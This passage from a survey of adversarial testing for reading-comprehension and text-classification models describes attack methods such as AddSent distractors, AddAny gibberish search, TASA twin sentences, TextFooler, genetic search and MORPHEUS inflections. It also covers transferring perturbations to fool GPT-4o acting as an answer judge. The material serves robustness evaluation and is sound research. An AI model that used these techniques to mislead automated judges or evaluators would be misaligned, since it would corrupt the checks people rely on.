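Translation also tends to preserve sentence structure, so the method misses many ordinary rewordings. For the picture questions, its successful edits changed 6.2 characters on average, while successful edits by people changed 18.1. The method is inaccurate on long texts too, so it is limited to single sentences and can reword a question but not a whole passage.

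### Paraphrasing whole questions

Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, trained a neural network to reword questions more freely. The network takes a question and a suggestion, which is a word or phrase that the new wording should contain. To find suggestions, a program looks up every run of up to six words from the question in PPDB, a database of millions of paraphrase pairs. Given a question ending "incompatible with what?", for example, the network can produce one ending "inconsistent with what?" Another model then scores how similar each new question is to the original, and the program keeps only those that score above 0.95.

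Even that strict-looking threshold did not ensure that paraphrases kept the original meaning. Gan and Ng had two crowdworkers rate each of 3,000 paraphrases, and the ratings put only 78.1% of them as equivalent to the original. A paraphrase can keep nearly all the words and still change the meaning. For instance, the network reworded a question about measures that the European Court of Justice "cannot uphold" as one about measures it "has not been able to uphold", which turns a legal limit into a report of past events.

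Gan and Ng accepted a paraphrase only if both crowdworkers agreed that it was equivalent, and they took at most one per original question, which left 1,062 questions. They did this without using the models under test, so the scores estimate how much ordinary variation in wording lowers a model's performance, rather than how much the hardest cases lower it.

Gan and Ng also wrote 56 questions by hand that were meant to cause errors. For each one, they looked in the passage for a wrong answer of the right type and reworded the original question using words near that answer. In one passage, "826 Doctor Who instalments have been televised since 1963", and the series moved to high definition with a special in 2009. The original question asks what year the show began to appear in HDTV, and the model correctly answers 2009. They changed the question to "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised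 in HDTV?" The new wording shares "since" and "televised" with the sentence about 1963, and the model answers 1963.

| Model | F1 on originals | F1 on the 1,062 paraphrases | F1 on originals | F1 on the 56 handwritten questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.78 | 87.63 | 89.31 | 63.18 |
| DrQA | 76.25 | 74.25 | 81.02 | 48.94 |
| BiDAF | 76.85 | 73.51 | 81.55 | 38.30 |

The ordinary paraphrases lowered each model's score by 2 to 3.4 points. The handwritten ones lowered scores by 26 to 43 points, but that set has only 56 questions. BERT's exact match on it fell from 82.14% to 57.14%, or from 46 correct answers to 32, a net loss of 14. BiDAF's net loss was 25 questions.

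The Doctor Who question also shows that the type of edit doesn't fully determine which fault it exposes in a model. Gan and Ng changed only the wording of the question, which normally tests for oversensitivity. But the model failed because of overstability, treating a sentence about being televised at all as if it were about being televised in HDTV.

A small average drop can hide many changed answers, because some answers change from wrong to right. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured this for 13 language models, including GPT-4.1, on factual and mathematical questions without a passage. A model wrote the paraphrases, and a program discarded any that shared at least 80% of their words with the original. The remaining paraphrases had to pass two checks of meaning, one by a language model and one by a model trained to decide whether each question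 implies the other. People who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed that the questions were equivalent in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset, well above the 2019 figure of 78.1%.

Accuracy typically moved by no more than 5 percentage points, but for up to 23% of questions the grade on the original wording differed from the most common grade across all wordings. Some of these mismatches don't affect accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, a response can be graded correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-3.5 had a mismatch rate of 21.8% there, but it answered only 9.1% of the original questions correctly, and only 6.8% by majority vote. At most 15.9% of questions, the sum of those two figures, can therefore have moved into or out of the correct category. For the remaining mismatches, at least 5.9% of questions, the model must have switched between a wrong answer and no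 answer.

Rewording questions matters less to a tester who only wants to know which of several models is best. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) paraphrased the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks, including RACE, a reading-comprehension set taken from school English exams. The scores of 34 models fell significantly, but their ranking stayed fairly stable.

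### Building a distractor with AddSent

Rewording the context is harder because the tester has to preserve every fact relevant to the question across several sentences. Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2020), in *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks*, tried it on SQuAD passages. People who checked 100 altered contexts found that the meaning was preserved in 83% of cases with paraphrased sentences and in 65% of cases with a quarter of the words replaced by their nearest neighbours in an embedding space. Ordinary paraphrasing caused few extra errors, but when the paraphraser had to avoid the five words that mattered most to the model's answer, F1 on 1,000 questions fell from 89.96 to 84.55.

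Part of that drop may come from invalid examples. In the example that Wu and colleagues print, the question is "Who led the Broncos with 105 receptions?", and the original passage credits Demaryius Thomas with that number. In the paraphrase, Thomas "was leading a team of 1,304 yards" and the 105 receptions are missing, so the altered sentence no longer contains the fact that the question asks about. The model switched to another player, and Wu and colleagues counted this as an error.

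Jia and Liang's AddSent method avoids the need for good paraphrases by leaving the question and the original passage unchanged and appending a distractor to the passage. The distractor must not mean the same as anything relevant in the passage, so edits that change the meaning become useful. The method has four steps, shown here for the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

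1. **Alter the question.** A program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, an electronic dictionary of relations between words. It replaces names and numbers with the nearest word of the same part of speech in GloVe, a standard set of word embeddings. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign", which gives "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" If the program finds nothing to change, it leaves the whole example unaltered.
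2. **Choose a fake answer.** Jia and Liang defined 26 types of answer, such as person or date, and picked one fake answer by hand for each type. The correct answer here is a proper noun that the software did not recognise as a name of any particular kind, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park".
3. **Turn both into a statement.** About 50 handwritten rules convert questions into statements according to their grammatical structure. The rule for this question gives "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
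4. **Have people correct and filter the result.** Five crowdworkers independently fix the grammar, which gives up to five versions. Three more crowdworkers remove versions that are ungrammatical or that contradict the correct answer.

AddSent then runs the model on every approved version and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. If there are no approved versions, it returns the original example. Jia and Liang also defined AddOneSent, which adds one approved version at random without running the model.

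AddSent's first step uses the same nearest-neighbour lookup that made the image attack fail on word vectors. The image attack failed because a neighbouring embedding often belongs to a different thing of the same kind, as with "Roma" and "Bologna". The lookup suits AddSent because it needs a name that resembles the original but refers to something else.

Jia and Liang's choice to put the sentence at the end of the paragraph was partly arbitrary. They avoided the middle because inserting it there could separate a pronoun from the name it refers to, and the beginning because readers expect a topic sentence there.

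### What the AddSent scores measure

Jia and Liang tested sixteen published models on 1,000 questions from SQuAD. Under AddSent, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. They had developed the method using only four of the models, so the result isn't due to tuning the attack to each one. The sixteen scores under AddOneSent, which adds an approved sentence chosen at random, average 46.6, so nearly three quarters of the drop remains.

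People also took the test, with three crowdworkers per question and a majority vote. They scored 92.6 F1 on the original examples, 79.5 on AddSent and 89.2 on AddOneSent. Careless mistakes may explain much of the 13-point drop on AddSent, because it keeps the worst result over as many as five versions of a question, and a different group of people may have slipped on each. If every group makes a careless mistake on 4% of questions regardless of the distractor, and the mistakes are independent, at least one of five groups will be wrong on 18% of questions. AddOneSent doesn't have this problem, so it gives the fairer comparison. On that test, people lost 3.4 points and the models lost nearly 29.

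Jia and Liang examined the questions that their four main models answered correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. In 96.6% of these failures, the model chose a span in the added sentence. When people went from a right answer to a wrong one, they chose from the added sentence only 27.3% of the time.

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh classified all 2,089 errors that ELECTRA-small, a model with 14 million parameters, made on AddSent examples. They found that only 20.7% came from distractors, while another 30.6% were partial matches, such as "Broncos" for "Denver Broncos". Many of the errors would presumably have occurred without any distractor, so the share that comes from distractors depends heavily on whether the analysis is restricted to questions that the model first answered correctly.

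To check validity, Jia and Liang read 100 randomly chosen failures of one model, a combination of several BiDAF networks. In the one invalid example they found, the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which is so close in meaning that the new sentence still contradicted the correct answer. This is the opposite of the "Roma" problem, since the neighbouring word is too similar rather than too different. The crowdworkers had not caught the error either. Seven other sentences had minor grammatical errors, including "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters."

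AddSent tests some questions harder than others. Among the questions on which this BiDAF model stayed correct, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those on which it failed. AddSent always changes at least one word. A long question still has many words in common with the distractor after this change, but in a short question the change can make the distractor irrelevant. The model also tended to stay correct when the question repeated a phrase from the passage. In 41.5% of its successes, the question shared a run of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0% of its failures. A high score on AddSent could therefore partly reflect short questions or questions copied closely from the text.

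Similarity to the question still matters for some recent models. *Lost in the Noise* compares random documents with distractors that a language model wrote for each question. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3 without distractors, 85.0 with random documents and 37.4 with the written distractors. For Gemini, making the input longer did little harm, but DeepSeek-R1 fell from 80.0 to 69.0 with random documents and to 67.2 with written distractors. *Lost in the Noise* filtered out distractors that might help with the problem, whereas Jia and Liang's crowdworkers filtered out AddSent sentences that contradicted the correct answer. Gemini's large drop is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the written distractors would have misled a careful human.

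### Twin answer sentences

AddSent does not change the sentence that contains the correct answer. *TASA* (Twin Answer Sentences Attack; Cao, Li and colleagues, 2022) edits this sentence and also adds a misleading copy of it.

They first tested how much models depend on matching words. In the passage for "In what city is the Moscone Center located?", the answer sentence is about an event held at the Moscone Center in San Francisco. They deleted every word of it except the answer and the ordinary content words it shares with the question, leaving "Was located San Francisco." Doing this throughout SQuAD lowered BERT's F1 by only 1.81 points from 88.23. F1 fell by 22.34 points when they kept the answer with only the shared function words, such as "the" and "in", so BERT evidently relies heavily on the shared content words, and not just on how the answer stands out in a short fragment.

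TASA first replaces pronouns in the passage with the names they refer to, which lets it edit sentences separately. It then finds the answer sentence and collects its keywords, meaning content words outside the answer that also occur in the question. To rank them, it hides one keyword at a time and measures the fall in the probability of the correct answer:

$$I_i = p(a \mid c, q) - p(a \mid c \text{ without } x_i, q)$$

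where $a$ is the correct answer, $c$ the context, $q$ the question and $x_i$ the keyword. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.4 without "investigated", for instance, that word has an importance of 0.5. The attack needs probabilities from the model, but no gradients. In order of importance, it replaces the keywords with synonyms from WordNet and PPDB, and after each replacement it keeps the five versions that lower the correct answer's probability most.

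TASA builds the misleading twin from the original answer sentence by keeping the keywords, changing names and other nouns to random ones of the same type, and replacing the correct answer with a false one. It then appends the most damaging version to the end of the passage. A model that matches keywords now finds all of them in the false sentence and fewer in the true one.

| Model | F1 on original SQuAD | F1 under TASA | F1 with only the twin | F1 with only the synonyms |
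|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 88.23 | 50.87 | 70.91 | 67.68 |
| SpanBERT-large | 94.00 | 65.50 | not reported | not reported |

The two edits do much more damage together than separately. TASA lowered BERT's F1 far more than TextFooler, a general synonym attack that left it at 78.18. TASA was less effective on datasets with long passages. On NewsQA, where passages average about 600 tokens, BERT's score fell from 65.57 to 53.46.

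TASA looks clearly stronger than AddSent in Cao and colleagues' tests, where AddSent left BERT's F1 at 64.58, but this might partly reflect how they selected the AddSent examples. They scored BERT on 3,560 examples, while Jia and Liang kept the worst version of each of 1,000 questions. BiDAF scores about 76 on unaltered questions in both papers, but its AddSent score is 49.19 in Cao and colleagues' test and 34.3 in Jia and Liang's. The higher figure is close to the 45.7 that Jia and Liang measured with AddOneSent. A tester who compares AddSent scores from different papers should first check how the sentences were selected.

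TASA causes a larger drop, but it also preserves the correct answer less reliably. Annotators who checked 150 examples found that the correct answer remained correct in only 79.1%. If the other 20.9% were all invalid, they could account for up to 21 of the 37 points that BERT lost. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the same annotators found that the answer remained correct in only 85.9% of examples from T3, an attack that leaves the original passage whole and mostly appends gibberish. Some of their rejections must therefore have other causes. For example, their instructions included the question "When did Luther and his wife live?" with "The Black Cloister" as its recorded answer, and no edit to the passage could make that pair correct.

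Cao and colleagues describe the altered passages as fluent, but their printed examples are not. In a passage about immunity, "Active immunity" became "Alive immunity", and the twin was "Active irradiation can also be generated artificially, through sword - cut." The model answered "sword - cut". In another passage, a subscription described as "often damaging" became "meticulously ionateing" in the twin.

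TASA's design explains much of this. It applies its quality filter only to the edited answer sentence, not to the twin. The filter subtracts the sentence's relative perplexity (how surprising it is to a language model, as a multiple of the original) from a similarity score, and the result must be at least −2. A sentence with a similarity of 0.9 can therefore be 2.9 times as surprising as the original and still pass. The reported fluency measures average over whole passages, in which most sentences are close to the original, so a very bad sentence barely changes them.

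### What rules buy and what they cost

TASA is a good example of what happens when a tester automates the rules completely. AddSent is more readable than TASA, mainly because people rewrote its sentences. With five editors per sentence, 1,000 questions require up to 5,000 corrections, and having three people check each version adds up to 15,000 judgements. Gan and Ng had two people rate 3,000 paraphrases to get 1,062 questions. Semantically equivalent adversarial rules take much less work to check, since a person can approve "? → ??" once for the whole dataset. But this works only for edits so simple that they are safe almost everywhere.

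In return, the tester gets readable text and a verifiable answer. A wrong answer is also easy to trace to a particular edit, such as a contraction or a changed name. Jia and Liang's search-based attack, AddAny, needs neither editors nor grammar rules, but it appends gibberish.

Gan and Ng object that even AddSent's grammatical sentences are unnatural and would not appear in real passages. The objection is fair for an encyclopedia article, and a tester who wants to predict errors in ordinary use would learn more from Gan and Ng's 1,062 paraphrases. The objection is weaker for a system that assembles its context from search results, which are quite likely to include a passage about the right event in the wrong year.

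The other drawback of rules is that they cover only the patterns somebody thought of. AddSent always puts the distractor last and draws on 26 fake answers, so it replaces every person's name with "Jeff Dean". Jia and Liang found that a model retrained on such sentences did well on AddSent, but did almost as badly as before when they moved the distractor to the start and changed the fake answers.

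## Searching for damaging words by querying the model

A tester can run a black-box attack instead of writing rules. The attack tries many edits on the model and keeps the ones that do damage.

Trying every possible edit would take far too long. Suppose a tester wants to alter a ten-token span and the vocabulary has 30,000 tokens. Replacing one token gives 10 × 29,999 altered texts, or about 300,000. Replacing two gives about 40 billion, because there are 45 ways to pick the positions and about 900 million ways to fill each pair. At 1,000 queries a second, testing the single replacements would take five minutes and the double ones about 15 months. Most of the resulting texts would be nonsense or would have a different correct answer. Practical attacks therefore allow far fewer replacements and submit only a tiny share of the combinations.

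### A goal, a set of replacements, constraints and a search method

*Searching for a Search Method* (2020) splits every attack of this kind into four components. The goal defines what counts as success, such as a wrong label. The transformation generates possible replacements, such as a word's nearest neighbours in an embedding space. The constraints reject altered texts that have drifted too far from the original. The search method determines which of the remaining texts to submit to the model, and in what order. *TextAttack* (2020), a software library, lists the components of each attack it implements, and a tester can replace one without changing the rest.

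In the notation of Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, the attacker wants an altered text $x'$ for which

$$G(F, x') = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad C_i(x, x') = 1 \text{ for every } i$$

where $F$ is the model, $G$ is the goal and each $C_i$ is a constraint that compares $x'$ with the original $x$. The search method does not appear in the formula. It affects only whether the attacker finds such a text, and how many queries that takes.

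The attack success rate depends on all four components. An attack that accepts looser synonyms will succeed more often even if its search is worse, so a higher success rate in a new paper may not come from a better search algorithm.

$G$ stays at 0 until the attack succeeds and becomes 1 when it does, so the search can't use it to measure progress. Most attacks therefore also track a graded score, such as one minus the probability of the correct label. The exact form of this score may not matter much. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) compared it with a score based on the gap between the correct label and the highest-scoring wrong label, and found no difference in its experiments.

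### AddAny in full

Jia and Liang's AddAny appends ten words of gibberish to the context. It can use any words, but it leaves the question and the original passage unchanged. The goal is to make the model's top answer score an F1 of 0.

1. Draw ten words at random from the 1,000 most frequent words in the Brown corpus, a standard collection of English text, and append them to the context.
2. Go through the ten positions in random order. For each one, make a list of 20 newly drawn common words plus every word in the question.
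3. Try each word on the list in that position, with the other nine words fixed, and get the model's probability for every possible answer. Keep the word that gives the lowest expected F1.
4. Repeat this pass over all ten positions up to six times, and stop as soon as the model's top answer has an F1 of 0.
5. If three passes have not been enough, draw four more random sequences and continue with all five in parallel.

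Expected F1 averages the score over everything the model might answer:

$$\mathbb{E}[F_1] = \sum_{a} p(a \mid c + s, q) \, F_1(a, a^*)$$

Here $c + s$ is the context with the added sequence, $q$ is the question and $a^*$ is the correct answer. Suppose the question is "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" and the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct answer, "Prague", and 0.1 to a wrong answer. One replacement changes these figures to 0.6 and 0.4. The top answer is still "Prague", so its F1 stays at 1 and the replacement looks useless by that measure. But expected F1 falls from 0.9 to 0.6, so the search keeps the replacement. Jia and Liang chose expected F1 because the F1 of the top answer stays flat and then jumps, which makes it hard to minimise.

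For a twelve-word question, the list at each position has about 32 words, so one pass over the ten positions takes about 320 queries. The first three passes take 960. The next three use five sequences and take 1,600 each, or 4,800 in total. A search that never succeeds uses about 5,760 queries, which is consistent with Jia and Liang's remark that AddAny can need thousands per example. This is a tiny fraction of the roughly $10^{30}$ ways to fill ten positions from about 1,000 words.

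Jia and Liang ran this search on BiDAF, another recurrent model called Match-LSTM, and an ensemble (a combination of several copies) of each. Average F1 across the four models fell from 75.7 to 6.7, compared with 31.3 under AddSent, which adds grammatical distractors. The ensembles were no safer than the single models, and the BiDAF ensemble's F1 fell to 2.7. They also read 100 of the added sequences that had fooled the BiDAF ensemble and found none that contradicted the correct answer.

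Much of the damage comes from the question's own words. AddCommon, a variant that draws only on the common words, lowers average F1 to 46.1, a much smaller fall. Even so, it is striking that ten common words with no deliberate connection to the question can lower a model's F1 by 30 points.

The sequences also work much better against the model that the search queried than against other models. In Jia and Liang's results, averaged over every pair of different models, AddAny examples made for one model leave another with an F1 of about 51, compared with 6.7 on the model they were made for. For AddSent, F1 is about 36 on other models and 31 on the original. The main exception is between closely related models, where AddAny sequences made for the BiDAF ensemble cut the single BiDAF model's F1 to 25.0. A tester can therefore reuse AddSent examples on a new model and still have a hard test, but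 has to run the AddAny search again, because the old examples would make the new model look more robust than it is.

### Ranking the words before replacing them

AddAny writes its own ten words, so it can treat every position alike. An attack that edits existing text should change as little as possible, so it has to identify the words that most affect the prediction. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which does this for classifiers. Much like TASA, TextFooler deletes each word in turn and measures how far the probability of the correct label falls. If the deletion alone changes the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's score. It then sorts the words by score and removes stop words such as "the", "when" and "none", because replacing them tends to make the text ungrammatical.

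TextFooler starts with the most important word and collects up to 50 candidate replacements whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that word's embedding. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at a right angle.) These embeddings were adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. The attack then discards candidates that have a different part of speech or that change the sentence too much according to the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into one vector.

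The attack then tries the remaining candidates on the model. If any of them changes the label, TextFooler returns the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. If none does, it makes the replacement that most lowers the correct label's probability and moves to the next word on the list. This search is greedy, meaning it makes the best replacement available at each step and never revises earlier ones.

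One film review in their test read "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and a recurrent classifier switched its label. On such reviews, which average 20 words, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% with an average of 166 queries. Most of this drop came from ranking the words, since accuracy fell only to 68.3% when Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words at random. The number of queries grows roughly in line with the length of the text, and news articles averaging 885 words took 4,403 queries each.

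*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) follows the same plan but ranks words and finds replacements differently. It ranks the words by covering each one with BERT's mask token instead of deleting it, so the other words keep their positions. It finds candidates by running the whole text once through an ordinary BERT model, which was trained to predict missing words, and taking the most probable words at each position. These candidates fit the surrounding sentence, whereas TextFooler lists a word's neighbours without considering the sentence.

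The text is unmasked at this stage because the visible word steers BERT's predictions towards words that resemble it. If "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", "dog" would be as good a guess as "cat". Even with the word visible, BERT can predict antonyms, because it does not separate them from synonyms. For sentiment tasks, Li, Ma and colleagues remove antonyms with a dictionary, but they concede that some candidates are still antonyms or irrelevant words.

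Rare words need an extra step because BERT splits them into pieces. If a word has $t$ pieces and BERT produces $K$ candidates for each, there are $K^t$ combinations, and the attack keeps those to which a language model assigns the highest probability. It then replaces words greedily in order of importance, as TextFooler does.

### Genetic search and its price

A greedy search can discard a replacement that would have led to a successful attack. Suppose a text has two replaceable words, and the model initially gives the correct label a probability of 0.80. Replacing the first word with synonym A lowers the probability to 0.70, while synonym B lowers it only to 0.75, so the search keeps A. Replacing the second word then lowers the probability to 0.60. If the search had kept B, the same second replacement would have lowered the probability to 0.45 and changed the predicted label.

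A genetic search avoids this problem by keeping many altered texts at once. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, begin with 60 copies of the text and make one replacement in each. The program picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours. It takes the word's eight nearest neighbours, keeps the four that a language model scores as most natural in that place, and uses whichever most raises the probability of the wrong label.

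Each text's fitness is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label. If the best text already fools the model, the search stops. Otherwise that text goes unchanged into the next generation, and the program fills the other 59 places with children. For each child, it picks two parents, with fitter texts more likely to be chosen, and takes each word at random from one parent or the other. This step, called crossover, could combine synonym B from one text with the second replacement from another. The program then makes one more replacement in the child, called a mutation. It ends the search without success after 20 generations or if it would have to change more than 20% of the words in a review.

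In each generation, the attack scores 60 texts and tries four candidates for nearly every child, which takes about 300 queries, or about 6,000 over a full run. It fooled a recurrent sentiment classifier on 97% of reviews, while a greedy search using the same replacement step fooled it on 52% and changed more words. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) still uses genetic search in GAversary, an attack on classifiers.

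The comparison in *BERT-ATTACK* gives the opposite impression. These are the results on Yelp reviews, where BERT scored 95.6% before the attacks.

| Attack | Accuracy after the attack | Words changed | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 5.1% | 4.1% | 273 |
| TextFooler | 6.6% | 12.8% | 743 |
| Genetic attack | 31.0% | 10.1% | 6,137 |

Judging by this table, genetic search uses eight times as many queries as TextFooler and works much worse. But the three attacks also differ in their constraints and in the replacement words they consider. The genetic attack chooses from at most four words at a time, while TextFooler starts with 50.

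Morris and colleagues separated the two effects by running both search methods against BERT on 1,000 short film reviews, first with TextFooler's own constraints and then with a stricter set. The stricter set requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between a word and its replacement and at least 0.98 between the original and edited sentences, and it rejects any edit that a grammar checker flags.

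| Constraints | Search method | Attack success rate | Queries per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose (TextFooler's) | Greedy | 91.1% | 77.0 |
| Loose (TextFooler's) | Genetic | 95.0% | 3,225.7 |
| Strict | Greedy | 10.6% | 27.1 |
| Strict | Genetic | 12.0% | 4,431.6 |

With equal constraints, genetic search is slightly better than greedy search. TextFooler had looked stronger because it accepted worse replacements. Changing the search method moves the success rate by 1.4 or 3.9 points, compared with about 80 for changing the constraints. Under the strict constraints, each additional success from genetic search takes roughly 315,000 more queries. That many would be hard to justify for most tests, and *Don't Search for a Search Method* states a similar view in its subtitle, "Simple Heuristics Suffice for Adversarial Text Attacks".

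Query counts also vary with the implementation. Jin and colleagues reported 166 queries per review for TextFooler on the same dataset, more than twice the 77 that Morris and colleagues measured. TextFooler's minimum word similarity is also uncertain, since Jin and colleagues give it as 0.7 and Morris and colleagues as 0.5. Anyone comparing two attacks should run both in the same software.

### What changes for question answering

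Replacing one word of a film review with a near-synonym rarely changes the correct label, because the review contains many other signs of its author's opinion, but the answer to a question can depend on a single word. Jin and colleagues noticed this difference when they attacked models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. "A kid is running" follows from a sentence about a kid in a red hat running, but "a girl is running" does not, even though "girl" is a near neighbour of "kid".

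An attack on a reading-comprehension model therefore needs a list of words that it must not change. The list must include the answer, wherever it appears in the context, because changing it may remove the recorded answer from the text. It should also include names, numbers and dates, in both the question and the sentences that bear on the answer, along with words such as "not", "before" and "largest". A standard stop-word list contains only some of these.

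The score also changes. Instead of a class probability, the attack can minimise $\log p(a \mid c, q)$, the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's start and end, which is the training loss with its sign reversed. It has to use probabilities rather than the raw scores from which the model computes them. For example, if the three tokens in the passage "falls under gravity" have start scores of 0.5, 1 and 4, "gravity" has a start probability of 0.93. Suppose the attack appends a word with a start score of 5 and the other scores stay the same. The probability of "gravity" drops to 0.26, but its raw score is still 4, so a search based on raw scores would not detect the progress. The program also has to find the answer's position again after each edit, since a replacement may have more tokens than the original word.

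A question-answering model can also be wrong in more ways than a classifier, whose label either changes or doesn't. For example, the model might shorten "Denver Broncos" to "Broncos". A search for any change in exact match will count such cases as successes. AddAny excludes them by requiring an F1 of 0.

*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) shows how to attack a classifier that returns an answer but no probabilities. The attack picks 30% of the positions at random and replaces the words there with random synonyms until the label changes. It then restores the original words one at a time for as long as the label stays wrong, and uses the result to start a genetic search. The first part would also work for question answering if the tester counted an F1 of 0 as success instead of a changed label.

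### Changing word endings in the question

*It's Morphin' Time! Combating Linguistic Discrimination with Inflectional Perturbations* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020) presents MORPHEUS, which avoids most of the trouble with synonyms by changing only the inflection of words, such as their tense or number. It deliberately does not require the result to be grammatical, and its edits resemble mistakes that second-language speakers make and forms found in some dialects of English. For example, when "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" became "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?", the model's answer changed from "2018" to no answer.

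The search goes through the question's nouns, verbs and adjectives in order. For each word, it tries the other forms within the same part of speech on the model and keeps the one that raises the loss most before moving to the next word. It stops if F1 reaches 0. If it gets to the end without success, it starts again from the original question and works backwards. A word usually has fewer than five forms, so a question with six such words needs at most about 50 queries for both passes, about a hundredth of AddAny's maximum.

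Like Jia and Liang, Tan and colleagues warn against using exact match or F1 to guide the search. As a control, they also had a program inflect the same kinds of words at random. The table gives F1 on answerable SQuAD questions.

| Model | Trained on | Original questions | Random inflections | MORPHEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | SQuAD 1.1 | 78.67 | 74.00 | 53.94 |
| BERT | SQuAD 1.1 | 93.14 | 90.90 | 82.79 |
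| SpanBERT | SQuAD 1.1 | 91.88 | 91.61 | 82.86 |
| BERT | SQuAD 2.0 | 81.19 | 74.13 | 57.47 |
| SpanBERT | SQuAD 2.0 | 88.52 | 84.88 | 69.47 |

BERT trained on SQuAD 1.1 lost about 2 points with random inflections and 10 with inflections chosen by the search. The 2-point drop better indicates how the model would handle a careless writer's mistakes, though real learners don't make mistakes at random. The 10-point drop comes from the worst combination that a search using little compute could find.

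Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 lost far more performance than those trained on the original SQuAD, even though every question in this comparison has an answer. Tan and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards predicting "no answer" when a question contains inflectional errors. A model trained on the original SQuAD can't predict "no answer" and often still finds the right span.

MORPHEUS examples, like AddAny's, transfer weakly to other models. BERT, trained on SQuAD 1.1, scored an F1 of 89.67 on questions altered to fool BiDAF and 90.90 on questions with random inflections, so the search lost nearly all its benefit when the questions were transferred.

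### Replacing words in the context

*Deceiving Question-Answering Models* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2024) introduces QA-Attack, which adapts the plan of TextFooler and BERT-Attack to passages. It leaves the question unchanged and scores each word of the context in two ways. The first score is the familiar fall in $\log p(a \mid c, q)$ when the word is removed. The second comes from the attention weights of a T5 model trained for question answering. Attention weights determine how much each token contributes to the representation of another, and T5 writes its answers instead of selecting a span. The attack rescales both sets of scores, adds them, and selects the five highest-scoring words.

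For each of these words, the attack puts a mask in the context and takes two suggestions from BERT. Among the altered contexts that change the answer, it returns the one with the largest gap between the model's scores for the new answer and the old one. The published pseudocode changes one word per candidate context, but the description and printed examples change several, so anyone rebuilding the attack has to choose. The removal step needs one query per word of context.

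Li, Ma and colleagues rejected masking because it can replace "cat" with "dog", and one of QA-Attack's printed examples has this fault. The question is "Who ruled the Duchy of Normandy?" The original passage says that the duchy became a formidable principality under Richard I. The attack changes "Richard I" to "William I", and the model's answer changes from "The French crown" to "William I of Normandy". The new answer is correct for the altered passage, which names William I as the ruler, and the original answer looks like the mistake. Names were not on any list of protected words, and QA-Attack counted the change as a success.

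On SQuAD 1.1, QA-Attack reportedly cut BERT's F1 from 88.5 to 6.42, compared with 23.04 for a version of TextFooler that edits only the context and 15.27 for TASA, which plants a misleading copy of the answer sentence. There are two reasons to distrust these figures. First, in Cao and colleagues' tests on SQuAD, TextFooler left BERT at 78.18 and TASA left it at 50.87, so the two sets of tests can hardly have measured the same thing. Second, Li, Ni and colleagues report an exact match of 13.31 alongside the F1 of 6.42. This is impossible under the standard scoring, which gives every exact match an F1 of 1, so the average F1 can't be lower than the share of exact matches.

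The comparison between the two rankings is more informative because it uses a single set-up. Combining them lowered F1 more than using either alone, for every number of selected words tested, on both SQuAD and a set of yes-or-no questions.

### Searching on a small model and testing a large one

Thousands of queries to a large commercial model are slow and expensive, so a tester might search on a small model and submit only the finished texts to the large one. The transfer results above are discouraging, and TextFooler's are no better. BERT was still 90.2% accurate on film reviews altered to fool a convolutional network.

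Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tried this on language models that act as judges. The judge reads a question and two long answers and predicts which answer people will prefer. For the small model, they trained ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT that accepts long texts, to make the same choice. Its choices matched people's in about 65% of 1,416 test cases. They then altered the answers with TextFooler and DeepWordBug, which inserts, deletes, swaps or substitutes characters in important words.

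TextFooler changed ModernBERT's choice in 15.6% of cases, and DeepWordBug changed it in 25%. GPT-4o agreed with people 69.4% of the time on the original answers. When it judged the altered texts, its accuracy fell by a relative 2.64% with TextFooler's synonyms and 10.67% with DeepWordBug's misspellings, or about 1.8 and 7.4 percentage points.

Jahan and colleagues conclude that large models are more vulnerable to misspellings than to synonyms. But their test can't show how much the search contributed, because it has no control with random misspellings like the random inflections in the MORPHEUS study. Some of the changed verdicts may also be reasonable, since the recorded preferences come from readers who saw the clean versions, and people might well prefer the other answer if one were full of typing errors.

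## Using gradients to choose replacement words

In a query-based search, the tester has to run the model on every replacement to measure its effect. A tester who has the model's parameters can instead use the gradient to estimate the effect of each possible replacement at once, then run the model on only the most promising ones.

### Scoring the whole vocabulary in one backward pass

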